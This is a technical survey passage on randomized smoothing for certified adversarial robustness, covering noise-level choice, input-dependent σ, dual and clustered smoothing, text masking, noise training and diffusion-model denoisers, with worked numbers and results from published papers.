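The proof starts with a smoothed classifier for small images with noise level σ. To classify an image twice as wide and twice as high, one adds noise of level 2σ, averages each two-by-two square of pixels, and passes the result to the original classifier. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so the original classifier still receives noise of level σ. The votes stay the same while the noise level added to the image has doubled, so the certified radius doubles too.

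This is correct, but the doubled radius gives no more protection against ℓ∞ attacks. The larger image has four times as many values, so √d also doubles and R/√d stays the same. A higher resolution therefore need not make ℓ∞ certification harder, but the classifier in the proof gains nothing from the extra detail.

A rough calculation shows how far this leaves ℓ∞ certificates from the usual limit of 8 grey levels. If the CIFAR-10 photographs were available at 224 by 224 pixels and were averaged down to 32 by 32, certifying a change of 8 grey levels on the large images would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 on the small ones. Cohen and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 classifier had a certified accuracy of 14% at radius 1.5, so it would have at most 14% at 1.74, compared with 10% accuracy from random guessing.

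Measured radii have also grown less with image width than the argument allows. ImageNet images are seven times as wide as CIFAR-10 images, but the radius at which certified accuracy falls to about 20% only roughly doubles, from about 1 on CIFAR-10 to about 2 on ImageNet. The comparison is loose because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten.

### Splitting the image in two

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, propose smoothing in fewer dimensions. They divide the pixels of an image between two smaller images, following a fixed pattern within each 2 by 2 block. A separate base classifier votes on noisy copies of each half, and the class with the largest combined vote wins. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top class on the two halves, the certified ℓ2 radius for the whole image is

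R = (σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The proof applies the ordinary theorem to each half. To overturn the combined vote, the attacker's perturbations of the two halves must have lengths that add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The smallest overall perturbation that meets this condition splits the length equally between the halves, and Pythagoras's theorem then gives the factor 1/√2. With σ = 0.5 and 90% votes on both halves, R is 0.91, compared with 0.64 for ordinary smoothing.

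Xia and colleagues motivate their method by saying that the ℓ2 radius of ordinary smoothing shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The bound they cite multiplies 1/√d by the typical length of the noise, which grows in proportion to √d when σ is fixed. The two factors cancel, which is consistent with the 2019 theorem, where d does not appear. Their plot shows a decline because they set σ to 1/√d. They give the rate for the new method as 1/√m + 1/√n, where m and n are the sizes of the halves. For equal halves this is about 2.8/√d, the same decline with a larger constant.

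The gain from 0.64 to 0.91 also assumes that the votes stay at 90% when each classifier sees only half the pixels. They can instead fall enough to cancel the gain, as they do for a linear classifier that relies equally on both halves. If the whole image lies at distance D from the boundary, each half lies at only D/√2 from its own boundary, and the new formula gives R = D, the same radius as ordinary smoothing.

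Xia and colleagues report substantial improvements in accuracy and certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Any such improvement must come from how trained networks behave on half-images, since the geometry alone does not guarantee one. The method also needs two classifiers that work on half-images, which someone with a single ready-made model may not have.

### Noise for text

Gaussian noise can't be added directly to text, because words aren't numbers. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a user with access to the inside of the model could add noise there. The certificate would then cover only changes up to a certain distance between embeddings, and an attacker who swaps one word for another may move the embedding a long way.

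The alternative is discrete noise. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists synonym substitution, random character changes, and masking (replacing words with a blank symbol) as examples. The certificate then covers attacks that change up to a certain number of words or characters.

Randomly masking words allows a simple proof of robustness. Suppose each word stays visible with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and the attacker replaces three words. The chance that all three are masked is 0.9³, or 73%. In those cases the model receives the same input as it would have without the attack, so the top class's share of the vote can fall by at most 27 percentage points. A top class with more than 77% of the vote therefore keeps its majority. Deleting words at random instead of masking them extends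 the proof to attackers who insert or remove words, because deleted words leave no gaps to show that the length has changed.

This kind of certificate has a maximum size, unlike the Gaussian one. Even if f returns the same label on every masked copy, if seven words are replaced, there is a 52% chance that at least one of them stays visible, which could be enough to change the majority label. The largest possible certificate is therefore six words, a limit set by the smoothing parameters regardless of the classifier. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023), which combines different noise distributions, lists this among the limitations it inherits from masking methods.

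The masking proof assumes nothing about f, but some related defences make assumptions about the model. SmoothLLM (2023) defends against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a language model give answers its developer trained it to refuse. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, collects the model's answer to each, and follows the majority verdict on whether the answers are harmful. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak stops working once at least k characters of the text the attacker added have changed. Whether this is true depends on the model and the attack. Users can test the assumption on known attacks by querying the model, but they cannot be sure it holds for new ones.

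### Images and text together

Some classifiers take both kinds of input. A filter for social media posts, for example, may have to judge a picture and a caption that are each harmless alone but hateful together. Delattre and colleagues show that certifying the picture against small ℓ2 changes and the caption against a few replaced words doesn't guarantee that the post is safe against both at once.

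For example, suppose the filter flags 75% of the noisy copies of a post, with σ = 0.5 for the picture and each word visible with probability 0.1. Replacing two words can lower the vote by at most 19 points, to 56%. Changing only the picture, by a length of 0.3, can lower the vote from 75% to 53%. Each attack fails alone, but together they can lower the vote to 37% for the worst-case f.

Delattre and colleagues' theorem gives this joint minimum exactly. It ranks every pair of noisy picture and noisy caption by how much more likely the attack makes it. The worst f flags pairs in that order, starting with those whose likelihood rises least, until it reaches the known vote. With text alone, many noisy captions tie in this ranking, and the calculation has to divide the ties. The Gaussian noise on the picture breaks them, so a single threshold separates the flagged pairs from the rest, and a one-dimensional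 search can find it. The user still has to take the worst result over all the word changes the attacker is allowed. Applying the two separate bounds one after the other would also be sound, but it gives a lower figure of 33%.

A safety filter can return the verdict "unsafe" without a majority vote. Delattre and colleagues certify only that verdict, and their filter returns it whenever the share of flagged copies exceeds a threshold well below one half. With a threshold of 10%, the post in the example would stay flagged under the joint attack. However, a harmless post would also be blocked if only a small share of its copies were flagged.

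The noise also has to preserve the link between picture and words. Delattre and colleagues tested a rival approach, which shows the classifier random parts of each input, on memes whose picture and words are hateful only in combination. The share of copies it flagged fell below the threshold whatever fraction of the input they kept, and it certified none of the examples.

### Outputs that are not labels

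A vote works only if different noisy copies of an input can produce the same output. A model that predicts a car's path returns a list of positions, and two noisy copies almost never give the same list. The usual substitute is to average the outputs, but this fails when the model predicts several distinct possibilities. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car at a junction that may turn left at once or wait for another vehicle to pass. Averaging the two paths produces one the driver would never take.

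The method first sorts the outputs into clusters. It then discards outliers within each cluster, averages the remaining outputs, and returns one of the averages at random, with a probability equal to that cluster's share of the samples. The base model can be random, and the user can choose any clustering algorithm.

The proof applies the Gaussian bound to each cluster as if it were a class. If a cluster holds 60% of the outputs, its share stays between 40% and 77% when an attacker moves the input by half of σ. The method combines these bounds to give a minimum probability that the output stays inside a chosen set of regions, one for each possibility the user wants to cover. This guarantee is weaker than a certificate for a label, because the prediction may still change within a region or move to another region in the set.

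Figueiredo and colleagues report that their predictions on driving-simulator data were 27% closer to the true distribution of paths than those of the previous smoothing method, and that collisions fell by 90% in a drone-control task. Earlier work on language models also clustered the outputs but discarded small clusters as likely products of an attack. Figueiredo and colleagues keep them because a rare path may lead to a crash.

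## Choosing the noise level

Raising the noise level σ increases the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A) for a given p_A, but it also obscures more of the input, which lowers p_A. The two effects cancel for a linear classifier. For other classifiers, the best σ depends on how well the model classifies noisy inputs.

As an illustration, take two imaginary models that classify the same image:

| σ | p_A, model A | R, model A | p_A, model B | R, model B |
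|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.28 |

The certified radius is largest at σ = 0.5 for model A and at σ = 1.0 for model B, which tolerates noise better. Doubling σ increases the radius only if Φ⁻¹(p_A) keeps more than half of its value. If p_A starts at 0.99, it has to stay above 0.88, and if it starts at 0.90, it has to stay above 0.74. Model A meets the first of these conditions but not the second.

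Real models differ in the same way. At radius 1.25 on CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues certified 17% of images with σ = 1.0 and 14% with σ = 0.5. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tested a ready-made classifier with a noise-removing model in front of it and found the opposite order, 14% with σ = 1.0 and 20% with σ = 0.5. A σ that suits one model can therefore be a poor choice for another. If the model is fixed, a user can compare values of σ just by querying it. Developers who train the model for a particular σ need a new training run for each value they try.

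### The 2019 ImageNet results

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, for each of three noise levels. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at several ℓ2 radii. The column for radius 0 shows ordinary accuracy, with no attacker.

| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
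| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

No single classifier is best at every radius. Someone who deploys the σ = 1.00 classifier to get 12% certified accuracy at radius 3 must also accept 38% at radius 0.5 and an ordinary accuracy of 44%.

Certified accuracy falls to zero at large radii because the number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. With the 100,000 samples per image that Cohen and colleagues used, no certified radius can exceed about 3.8σ, even if every sample gets the same label. That limit is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.50. The summary table in their paper mistakenly lists σ = 0.50 as the best choice for radius 2, with an ordinary accuracy of 57%. The detailed table in their appendix gives a certified accuracy of 0% for that combination and 19% for σ = 1.00.

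These figures are now mainly of historical interest. With σ = 0.5 and a modern noise-removing model, Sun and colleagues measured 52% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. A small σ still gives better accuracy at small radii and none at large ones.

At high σ, accuracy falls because of abstentions as well as wrong answers. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, repeated Cohen and colleagues' evaluation and counted abstentions separately. As σ increased from 0.12 to 1.00, wrong answers rose from 15% to 24% and abstentions from 4% to 29%. The procedure abstains whenever it cannot show that p_A is above one half, and heavy noise often spreads the votes over several classes.

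Some of those abstentions are avoidable, because the general formula can certify a radius even when p_A is below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this helps most at large σ, where the votes are most spread out. Results based on the two-class formula therefore make heavy noise look somewhat worse than it is.

### Classes that lose more than others

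Average figures also hide large differences between classes. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at noise levels from 0.12 to 3.00 and measured the accuracy of each class separately:

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Mean radius, all images | Mean radius, correctly labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 68% | 93% | 0.28 | 0.34 |
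| 0.50 | 42% | 82% | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 21% | 73% | 0.50 | 1.07 |
| 3.00 | 1% | 41% | 0.32 | 1.80 |

Cats were the worst class at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00. The mean certified radius over all images, with wrong labels counted as zero, is almost the same at σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00, but the worst class is half as accurate at σ = 1.00. The mean over correctly labelled images is even more misleading, because it keeps rising as σ increases while the classifier becomes useless for some classes.

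*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) proves that even a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large mean certified radius. For example, a classifier that always answers "cat" is right on a tenth of CIFAR-10, and because its answer never changes, its certified radius on those images can be made as large as one likes by taking more samples. A safer way to choose σ is to decide which radius matters, compare certified accuracy at that radius on held-out images, and then check the result for each class.

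Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the differences between classes to the shape of each class's region, the set of inputs that receive its label. Suppose f returns "cat" only inside a ball of radius 1. "Cat" gets the most votes at the centre of the ball, so if "cat" loses its majority there, it has no majority anywhere. In one dimension this happens when σ exceeds 1.48. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.65 in three dimensions and 0.14 in fifty. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image the limit is 0.018, because the typical length of the noise grows with the square root of the dimension and nearly every noisy copy lands outside the ball.

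Any bounded decision region provably shrinks when the noise level σ is large enough, and vanishes as σ increases further. A region shaped like a narrow cone never vanishes, but its tip moves inward by a distance proportional to σ.

All possible images, with pixel values between 0 and 1, fit inside a ball of radius √d/2, where d is the number of pixel values in an image. Mohapatra and colleagues conclude that if a class's region lies entirely within that ball, smoothing cannot certify any input for the class once σ reaches about 0.71, whatever the image size. Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier still had 47% accuracy at σ = 1.0, so its regions must extend well outside the set of possible images. Ordinary training includes no inputs from outside that set, so it does little to control what a network does there. Noise training, which adds Gaussian noise to the training images, does include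 such inputs.

Mohapatra and colleagues tested how much training with noise helps by smoothing networks trained without it. At σ = 0.25, at least three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had zero accuracy. At σ = 0.5, so did at least three quarters of the ImageNet classes, although the best class still had 56%. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.12, class accuracies ranged from 0% to 100% without noise training and from 67% to 94% with it.

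Noise training therefore offsets much, but not all, of the shrinking. Mohapatra and colleagues also tried training on several noisy copies of each image in every step. At σ = 1.0, ten copies raised the worst class from 22% to 28%, but fifty copies lowered it to 3%. They attribute this to noise training expanding compact classes, which at high σ can expand some so far that they cover other classes' regions.

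The experiments don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from geometry. Noise also removes detail, and a classifier may need more detail to tell a cat from a dog than to recognize a ship. That would widen the gap between classes even if no region shrank.

### Why σ cannot simply vary with the input

No single σ suits every image, so several research groups in 2020 and 2021 searched for the σ that gave the largest radius at each test image. They then used that σ in the 2019 formula.

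If the system chooses σ separately for each input, the resulting certificates are not valid. The theorem requires the same σ at x and x + δ, but an attacked image may get a different σ from the original.

Súkeník and colleagues give a counterexample in two dimensions. The base classifier returns label 1 inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin and label 0 elsewhere. For an input 50 units from the origin, the certified radius keeps growing as σ increases. At σ = 20, fewer than one noisy copy in 10,000 lands in the circle, so the formula gives a radius of about 77. The origin is within that distance, so under the certificate it should also get label 0. But when the origin is the input, a search that starts at σ = 0.25 selects an even smaller value. Almost every noisy copy then stays inside the circle, and the system returns label 1.

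If σ were 20 everywhere, there would be no contradiction. The circle would get only about 0.1% of the votes even at the origin, so the smoothed classifier would return 0 there too. The formula gives a correct radius for that classifier, but the system in use is a different classifier.

One team later acknowledged the problem with its method and added a memory that stores every certified ball. The revised system gives a ball's label to any later input that falls inside it, and shrinks new balls so that they don't overlap old ones. Súkeník and colleagues object that the answers now depend on the order in which inputs arrive, and that two phones running the same classifier could disagree unless they shared their memories.

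They also point out that, with a memory, the formula for the radius is no longer needed. One could use almost no noise and assign every image the same radius, as long as the balls around the test images didn't overlap. They estimate that a radius of 4 or 5 would be safe for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which would far exceed any genuine result but provide no information about the classifier.

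*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same concern about later methods whose noise depends on both the input and the perturbation.

### How slowly σ has to change

A certificate can still be valid when σ varies, if the proof accounts for the variation. Súkeník and colleagues repeat the search for the worst base classifier with different noise levels at the two inputs. The worst classifier now assigns one label inside a ball and the other everywhere outside it, instead of splitting the space into two half-spaces.

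Even a small change in σ can change the label that the smoothed classifier gives an image. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise has an almost constant length. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, the length is about 27.7 and rarely differs from that by more than 1. Reducing σ by 5% shortens it to about 26.3. If f returns B within 26.6 of the image and A beyond that, it returns A on 99.9% of the noisy copies at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.475, it returns B on about 80% of them, so the smoothed classifier's label for the same image changes from A to B.

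For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, Súkeník and colleagues calculate that no certificate can cover a neighbouring input whose σ is less than 95.3% of the original image's σ. For ImageNet the limit is 99.4%. These limits apply even when the two inputs are almost identical, and they tighten as the inputs move apart.

They then built a method that stays within these limits. It sets σ according to the average distance from the input to its 20 nearest training images, and lets σ change by only about 1% or 2% per unit of distance. On CIFAR-10, this gave better certified accuracy than a constant σ at noise levels of 0.12 and 0.25, but generally worse at 0.50. Ordinary accuracy and the differences between classes did not change significantly. Numerical problems prevented them from using the method on ImageNet.

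### Certifying the choice of σ

Sun and colleagues' *Dual Randomized Smoothing* allows much larger differences in σ. The system chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and certifies both that choice and the label. (Xia and colleagues' image-splitting method has the same name but is unrelated.)

A second network, the variance estimator, chooses σ by majority vote over noisy copies of the input. This vote is randomized smoothing with a fixed noise level, so the ordinary theorem gives a radius R_σ within which the chosen σ cannot change. The system then smooths the main classifier with that σ and computes the usual radius R_c for the label. The final certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

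Within R_σ, every input gets the same σ, so the system behaves like a classifier with that σ everywhere. The 2019 theorem guarantees that classifier's prediction out to R_c, so the system's prediction is certified up to the smaller of R_σ and R_c. If each stage has a failure probability of 0.05%, the chance that either fails is at most 0.1%. Splitting the allowed failure probability this way barely reduces the radius, which falls from 2.290 to 2.288 in one of Sun and colleagues' examples.

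Sun and colleagues' dual method seems to avoid Súkeník and colleagues' limit because the limit applies to pairs of inputs with different σ, and the method never certifies such a pair. Its σ can jump from 0.25 to 1.0, but every certified ball has to stop before the jump. Sun and colleagues instead credit their use of a Lipschitz argument in place of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but the argument above works with either.

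The method gives a compromise between noise levels. These are Sun and colleagues' certified accuracies on ImageNet, with σ either fixed or chosen from 0.5 and 1.0:

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74% | 64% | 52% | 35% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56% | 48% | 37% | 29% | 24% |
| Dual, classifier unchanged | 68% | 55% | 40% | 28% | 16% |
| Dual, classifier fine-tuned | 74% | 61% | 48% | 34% | 17% |

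At every radius above zero, one of the fixed noise levels does better than the dual method, so a fixed σ is the better choice when only one radius matters. The dual method suits someone who wants reasonable results over a range of radii. Compared with σ = 0.5, the fine-tuned version loses about four points at radii 0.5 and 1.0 and gains 17 at radius 2.0. On CIFAR-10, it beats σ = 1.0 in both ordinary accuracy (71% against 48%) and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 (7% against 5%).

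Sun and colleagues report relative improvements in certified accuracy of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, compared with an earlier method that also varies σ between inputs. At radius 1.0, for example, certified accuracy rose from 41% to 48%. At radius 2.0 the earlier method did better, with 25% against 17%.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 samples took 22.6 seconds on one graphics processor, about 60% longer than the 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing. Training takes much more computation on ImageNet. To train the variance estimator to predict the best σ, Sun and colleagues first had to estimate the certified radii of the training images at each noise level, which took 42 hours on 128 processors.

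The variance estimator can be any network, and a poor one reduces the certified radius but doesn't invalidate the certificate. Its training labels require only queries to the main classifier. Fine-tuning that classifier requires access to its parameters, so a user who can only submit inputs and read labels must use the unchanged version. That version certifies 40% at radius 1.0, compared with 48% for the fine-tuned one.

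## Preparing a base classifier that keeps its answer under noise

The theorem applies to any base classifier f, but the radius depends on p_A, which depends on how f behaves on noisy inputs. To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, an ordinary image classifier trained on clean photographs would have to return the same label on about 98% of the noisy copies. At σ = 0.5 it would have to do so on only 84%, but the images would be much noisier.

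Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, measured how far an ordinary network falls short. They took a ResNet-50 that comes ready-made with the PyTorch software library, smoothed it without changing it, and compared it with a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. They also tried placing a noise-removing model in front of the unchanged network. These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet, with the best noise level chosen for each radius:

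| Preparation | Access to the classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Queries | 4% | 0% |
| Denoiser trained on surrogate models | Queries | 31% | 12% |
| Denoiser trained through the classifier | Parameters, read only | 33% | 14% |
| Noise training | Parameters, changed | 52% | 39% |

(Cohen and colleagues' original figures for noise training were two or three points lower.)

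*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gap at a fixed noise level of 0.5. On ImageNet, standard smoothing certified 0.2% of images at radius 0.5 for a network trained on clean images and 45.4% for one trained with noise. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.8% and 41.4%. Even at radius 0, where the smoothed classifier only has to get the label right without abstaining, the figure for the clean-trained ImageNet network was 0.4%.

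These near-zero figures are consistent with the theorem, but they show that smoothing doesn't give every classifier a useful certificate. Lin and colleagues argue that the need for noise training makes the method less appealing as an addition to a finished model. How serious this is depends on how much the user can change the classifier.

### Noise training

Noise training requires a small change to an ordinary training program. Each time the program loads an image, it adds fresh Gaussian noise, usually with the same σ used for certification. It keeps the correct label and updates the weights as usual.

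Suppose the training loss (the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability) averages 0.1 over the noisy copies of one image. The average probability of the correct label is then at least e^(−0.1), or about 0.90, because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The network can therefore give that label a probability of one half or less on at most 19% of the copies. It predicts the correct label on the rest, so p_A is at least 0.81, which gives a radius of at least 0.44 at σ = 0.5. Lowering an ordinary loss on noisy images thus raises this lower bound on the certified radius.

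This recipe does not specify the kind of layers in the network, but it requires the training data, the computing power to train, and permission to change the model.

Later versions train on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, penalize disagreement between noisy copies, or train several networks to work together. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) collects the published ImageNet results for these methods. The best results were 57% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 23% at radius 3, eight and eleven percentage points above Cohen and colleagues' plain version.

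Training a large model from scratch is often impractical, but a user may be able to adapt an existing one to noise instead. In *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, Fu and Wang (2024) took a pretrained Vision Transformer (ViT), a Transformer that reads an image as a sequence of small patches. They froze its 86.6 million weights and trained a small number of additional ones on noisy images. One version, LoRA, adds the product of two very thin matrices to some of the network's large matrices and has only 81,000 trainable weights. On CIFAR-10 this certified more images than retraining all the weights did. On ImageNet a strong denoiser in front of the unchanged network still did slightly better. The method uses far fewer resources than full noise training, but someone still has to insert the new weights into the model.

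### Removing the noise before the classifier sees it

Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier alone. A second model, the denoiser, receives the noisy image and tries to restore the original, and the classifier labels the result. Write C for the unchanged classifier and D for the denoiser. The base classifier that votes is then

f(u) = C(D(u)).

The denoiser acts after the noise is added, so it counts as part of f and the 2019 theorem applies unchanged. Salman and colleagues stress that the certificate applies to the combination of the denoiser and C, not to C alone. The combination can be less accurate than C on clean images because it labels restored images instead of the originals.

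Earlier defences also tried to clean images before classifying them, but stronger attacks broke these defences. They relied on removing the attacker's perturbation, which the attacker could design to survive the cleaning. Here the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender adds from a known distribution.

Salman and colleagues tried two losses for training the denoiser. The first is the mean squared error, the usual choice for restoring images:

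L_MSE = E ‖D(x + z) − x‖².

Here E is the average over training images x and noise z. This loss requires only images, with no labels and no classifier. But it treats all pixels alike, although an error in the background may not matter and a small error around an animal's eyes may change the classifier's prediction.

The second loss, which they call the stability objective, measures what happens to the classification:

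L_stab = E [ −log P_C( C(x) | D(x + z) ) ].

P_C(c | u) is the probability that the classifier gives to label c for image u. The target C(x) is the classifier's answer on the clean image, so this loss doesn't need true labels either. The loss is 0.11 if the classifier gives its original answer a probability of 0.9 after denoising, and 2.3 if that probability falls to 0.1. Using the true labels as targets worked about equally well.

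Minimizing the second loss requires gradients through C to calculate how each pixel of the restored image affects the classifier's output. This takes access to the classifier's parameters but doesn't change them. On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues first trained the denoiser with the squared error for about nine hours on four GPUs, then spent another 36 to 42 hours on the stability objective. They needed a separate denoiser for each σ.

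The second stage left visible artefacts in the restored images, which looked worse than those from the squared error alone but produced better certificates. A denoiser can preserve what a particular classifier uses while making the image look less faithful to a person, so a standard measure of image quality is a poor guide to choosing a denoiser.

### When the user can only send queries

Someone who can't compute gradients through C can train the denoiser on a surrogate, a different classifier whose weights are available, and hope that the denoiser also works with C. For the ImageNet ResNet-50, using surrogates lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 33% to 31%.

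The ImageNet experiment was a fairly easy test of transfer, because the surrogates, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, were smaller members of the target's family and were trained on the same images. Much more accuracy was lost on CIFAR-10. At radius 0.5, a denoiser trained through the target classifier reached 41% certified accuracy, close to the 45% from noise training, but one trained on surrogates reached only 20%, although Salman and colleagues used up to 14 surrogates of several architectures. The two-point loss on ImageNet therefore can't be taken as typical of working without the target's gradients.

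They also tested the surrogate approach on four commercial services whose models they could not inspect: Microsoft's Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition and Clarifai. They took the label with the highest confidence score as each service's answer. They certified 100 ImageNet images on each service at σ = 0.25, sending 100 noisy copies of each image, which limited the certified radius to about 0.38. They used one denoiser trained on squared error alone and others that had also been tuned on a ResNet-18, ResNet-34 or ResNet-50.

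Smoothing certified more images with either kind of denoiser than with the bare services, and the surrogate-tuned denoisers generally did best. However, the main comparison shows only the best of the three surrogate-tuned denoisers for each service, chosen afterward on the same 100 images, which somewhat overstates their accuracy. With so few images, a measured accuracy can also easily be five points off. The experiment still matters for the independence claim because it shows that a user can prepare a classifier without seeing or changing any part of it. All the preparation took place on the user's own computer, before the image was sent to the service.

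Fu and Wang propose a different way to prepare a closed model. A small network computes a faint pattern for each image, and the user adds the pattern to the image before sending it. To train the network without access to gradients, they shift all its parameters by a small random amount in one direction and then the other, and use the difference in loss to roughly estimate the gradient. The loss is calculated from probabilities or scores, so the method would not work with a service that returns only a label. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, the method labelled 83% of images correctly, compared with 60% for a small denoiser of the kind Salman's group used.

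Fu and Wang's formula computes the pattern from the clean image and then adds the noise. Any step before the noise lies outside f, so the theorem certifies changes to the patterned image, not to the original. An attacker who alters the original also alters the pattern, so the patterned image may change by more than the attacker changed the original. A certificate for the original image would need a bound on how much such changes can alter the pattern. It is simpler to add the noise first and compute the pattern from the noisy image, which makes the pattern part of f.

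### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini and colleagues replaced the specially trained denoiser with a ready-made diffusion model, a type of model that developers train to generate pictures. Such a model learns by removing noise from training images. It sees mixtures of the form

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where x is a clean image, ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and t is a step number. As t increases, α_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0, so the image fades while the noise grows. The model learns to estimate x from x_t and t.

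Randomized smoothing adds noise without fading the image, which gives x + σε. Multiplying this by √α_t gives √α_t · x + σ√α_t · ε, which has the same form as the model's training images if σ√α_t equals √(1 − α_t). Squaring both sides and dividing by α_t gives the matching condition:

σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t.

Each vote then takes five steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise of level σ to the image.
2. Find the step t that satisfies the matching condition.
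3. Multiply the noisy image by √α_t.
4. Run the diffusion model once and keep its estimate of the clean image.
5. Pass the estimate to the classifier and count the label it returns.

These diffusion models expect pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1. Noise with σ = 0.25 on the usual scale becomes 0.5 on the wider one, so the condition gives α_t = 0.8. The radius computed on the wider scale must be halved before it can be compared with other results, as Carlini and colleagues do.

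A diffusion model normally generates a picture by running hundreds of times, removing a little noise and adding back slightly less at each step. Carlini and colleagues found that running it once worked better for certification and took far less computation. A single run produces a blurry image that is mostly faithful to the original photograph. The full procedure produces sharp, realistic details, but some of them were never in the photograph, and the classifier may confidently label the image based on those.

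The same diffusion model serves every value of σ, which saves training. Training on the full range of noise levels also makes the denoiser better, evidently because training on lighter and heavier noise helps at the level in between. On CIFAR-10 with noise of level 0.5, a classifier labelled 60% of the restored images correctly when the diffusion model was trained only at that level, and 72% when it was trained on the full range.

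For ImageNet they combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with BEiT, a Transformer classifier of 305 million parameters that is 88.6% accurate on clean images. They trained neither. The table compares certified accuracy with the best result at each radius among the specially trained classifiers they list:

| | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoiser with BEiT | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
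| Best specially trained classifier | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

The advantage is large at small radii and disappears by radius 1.5. At radius 3 the ready-made pair is ten points behind, although the paper's text gives the difference as seven. Carlini and colleagues suggest that under heavy noise the diffusion model tends to hallucinate features of the wrong class.

Sampling may also explain part of the deficit. They used 10,000 noisy copies per ImageNet image, a tenth of the number Cohen and colleagues used. At σ = 1.0, certifying a radius of 3 with 10,000 copies requires that at most three receive other labels. With 100,000 copies, about 100 can, which is roughly three times the proportion.

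More recent ImageNet figures are in a similar range. With σ fixed at 0.5, Carlini and colleagues' pair certified 68% at radius 0.5 and 54% at radius 1.0, a few points more than the ready-made models that Sun and colleagues tested three years later. In Lin and colleagues' 2026 comparison, also at σ = 0.5, the noise-trained methods certified 41% to 59% at radius 0.5. Their own method reached 58% without noise training, but it uses the model's internals to calculate the certificate instead of counting votes.

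### How much the classifier contributes

The 71.1% result came from using both a better denoiser and a much better classifier than earlier work had used. In *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2024) placed the same kind of ImageNet diffusion denoiser in front of an ordinary ResNet-50 and certified 49.2% of images at radius 0.5, which helps separate the effects of the denoiser and the classifier.

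At radius 0.5, certified accuracy is 33% for a ResNet-50 behind Salman's denoiser, 49% for a ResNet-50 behind a diffusion model, and 71% for BEiT behind a diffusion model. The three experiments used different samples of images, so the differences are approximate, but changing the classifier seems to have helped at least as much as changing the denoiser. A noise-trained ResNet-50 reached 48.6% in Choi and colleagues' tests, so for this architecture the diffusion denoiser matches noise training at radius 0.5 without any change to the classifier. At radius 1.0 the diffusion denoiser did worse, with 33.2% against 37.0% for noise training.

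BEiT leads partly because its ordinary accuracy is higher. It also keeps more of that accuracy, with a certified accuracy at radius 0.5 that is 80% of its ordinary accuracy, compared with 66% for the ResNet-50.

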